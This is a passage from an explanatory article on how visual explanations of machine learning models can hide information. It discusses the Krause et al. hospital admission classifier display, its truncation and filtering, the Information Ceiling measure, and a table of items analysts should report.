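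The researchers then watched a demonstration of the new method, and nine of the 11 agreed that it supported the analysis better overall. But they already knew the right answers by then, so Angelini and colleagues measured the researchers' opinions rather than their accuracy. The method clearly saves computation, but nobody has tested whether readers who steer the analysis also understand the model better.

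### Three features and a marker

A display used in a hospital shows how much of an explanation can fail to reach its reader. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a year-long collaboration with a doctor and a machine learning expert at a New York medical centre. The team wanted to predict early which emergency patients the hospital would admit, so that staff could prepare beds sooner. The first dataset covered 5,980 patients and recorded which of 398 medications each had received.

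To explain a prediction, the software removed medications from the patient's record one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changed the score most, until the prediction flipped. The removed medications were the explanation. The display grouped patients with identical explanations into one row, which showed the group's size and number of wrong predictions.

Each row showed only the first three medications of an explanation. A marker showed how many more there were, and users could point at the row to see the full list. Krause and colleagues reasoned that people can easily interpret only short explanations, and that many long explanations usually indicate a problem with the model, such as overfitting, in which case the individual features matter less.

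The marker shows how much is missing, but not what. Two groups that share their first three medications and differ in the fourth look the same until the user opens both lists. The reason for the cut-off is also in tension with the team's decision to remove the original algorithm's limit on length. They removed it because long explanations can reveal surprising cases, but the display shortens those explanations most.

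The most important omission was an interaction between drugs, and the cut-off did not cause it. The most common explanation was a single medication, sodium chloride, which staff give through a drip. Its row had no hidden features, but it contained both patients the model predicted would be admitted and patients it predicted would go home. In a more detailed view, the patients predicted to go home had received only sodium chloride, while those predicted to be admitted had also received certain other drugs.

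Filters can hide more detail. For part of the analysis, the team removed explanations that applied to 20 patients or fewer. The test set had 4,784 patients, so a dangerous combination of drugs that affected 0.3% of them, or about 14 people, would not have appeared on the list.

Still, the display helped the team find serious faults. In a later, much larger dataset, one group of 62,776 patients, about half of the test set, had no recorded medication, which suggested an error in data collection. When the team added diagnoses to the data, the model became much more accurate, but the explanations now consisted almost entirely of diagnoses. Doctors make the final diagnosis at about the time they decide on admission, so the model was no longer predicting that decision early. Krause and colleagues judged the less accurate model, based on medications alone, more useful.

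### Noticing what is missing

A display can mark the features it has cut off, because the software has a record of them, but it can't mark an interaction that nobody looked for, such as the one behind the flat curve for x₂.

The reader needs some way to compare the display with the model itself. One is the spread of the ICE curves around their average, which requires no extra queries. Britton proposes another, the Information Ceiling, which predicts the model's outputs using only the information in a display and measures the error. It therefore tests the information shown to the reader, not the surrogate behind it. By this measure, VINE did better than ordinary partial dependence plots on several datasets.

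*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and where local and global explanations disagree. The share of cases is useful alongside an average because an average can hide large errors for a few people, such as the patients who take two particular drugs together. A disagreement shows that at least one explanation leaves something out, as when the global curve for x₂ is flat but a local surrogate has a slope of 1.5.

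A reader can ask for five things with any explanation. The last column gives them for the two-region explanation of the example model, assuming 100 background rows, five grid points per curve and another 1,000 queries to check the result.

| Item | What the analyst should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which inputs the explanation covers | All inputs between −1 and 1, in two regions divided at x₃ = 0 |
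| Number of queries | How many went into the explanation and how many into checking it | 1,500 for the three features' curves and 1,000 for the check |
| Repeat-run variation | How much the results change with a new sample | About 0.12 in each slope for x₂ |
| Misfit | The average error and the largest known error | 19% of the variance, with errors of up to 1.5 |
| Known omissions | What the display hides and what nobody tested | In the upper region, the slope for x₂ really ranges from 0 to 3 |
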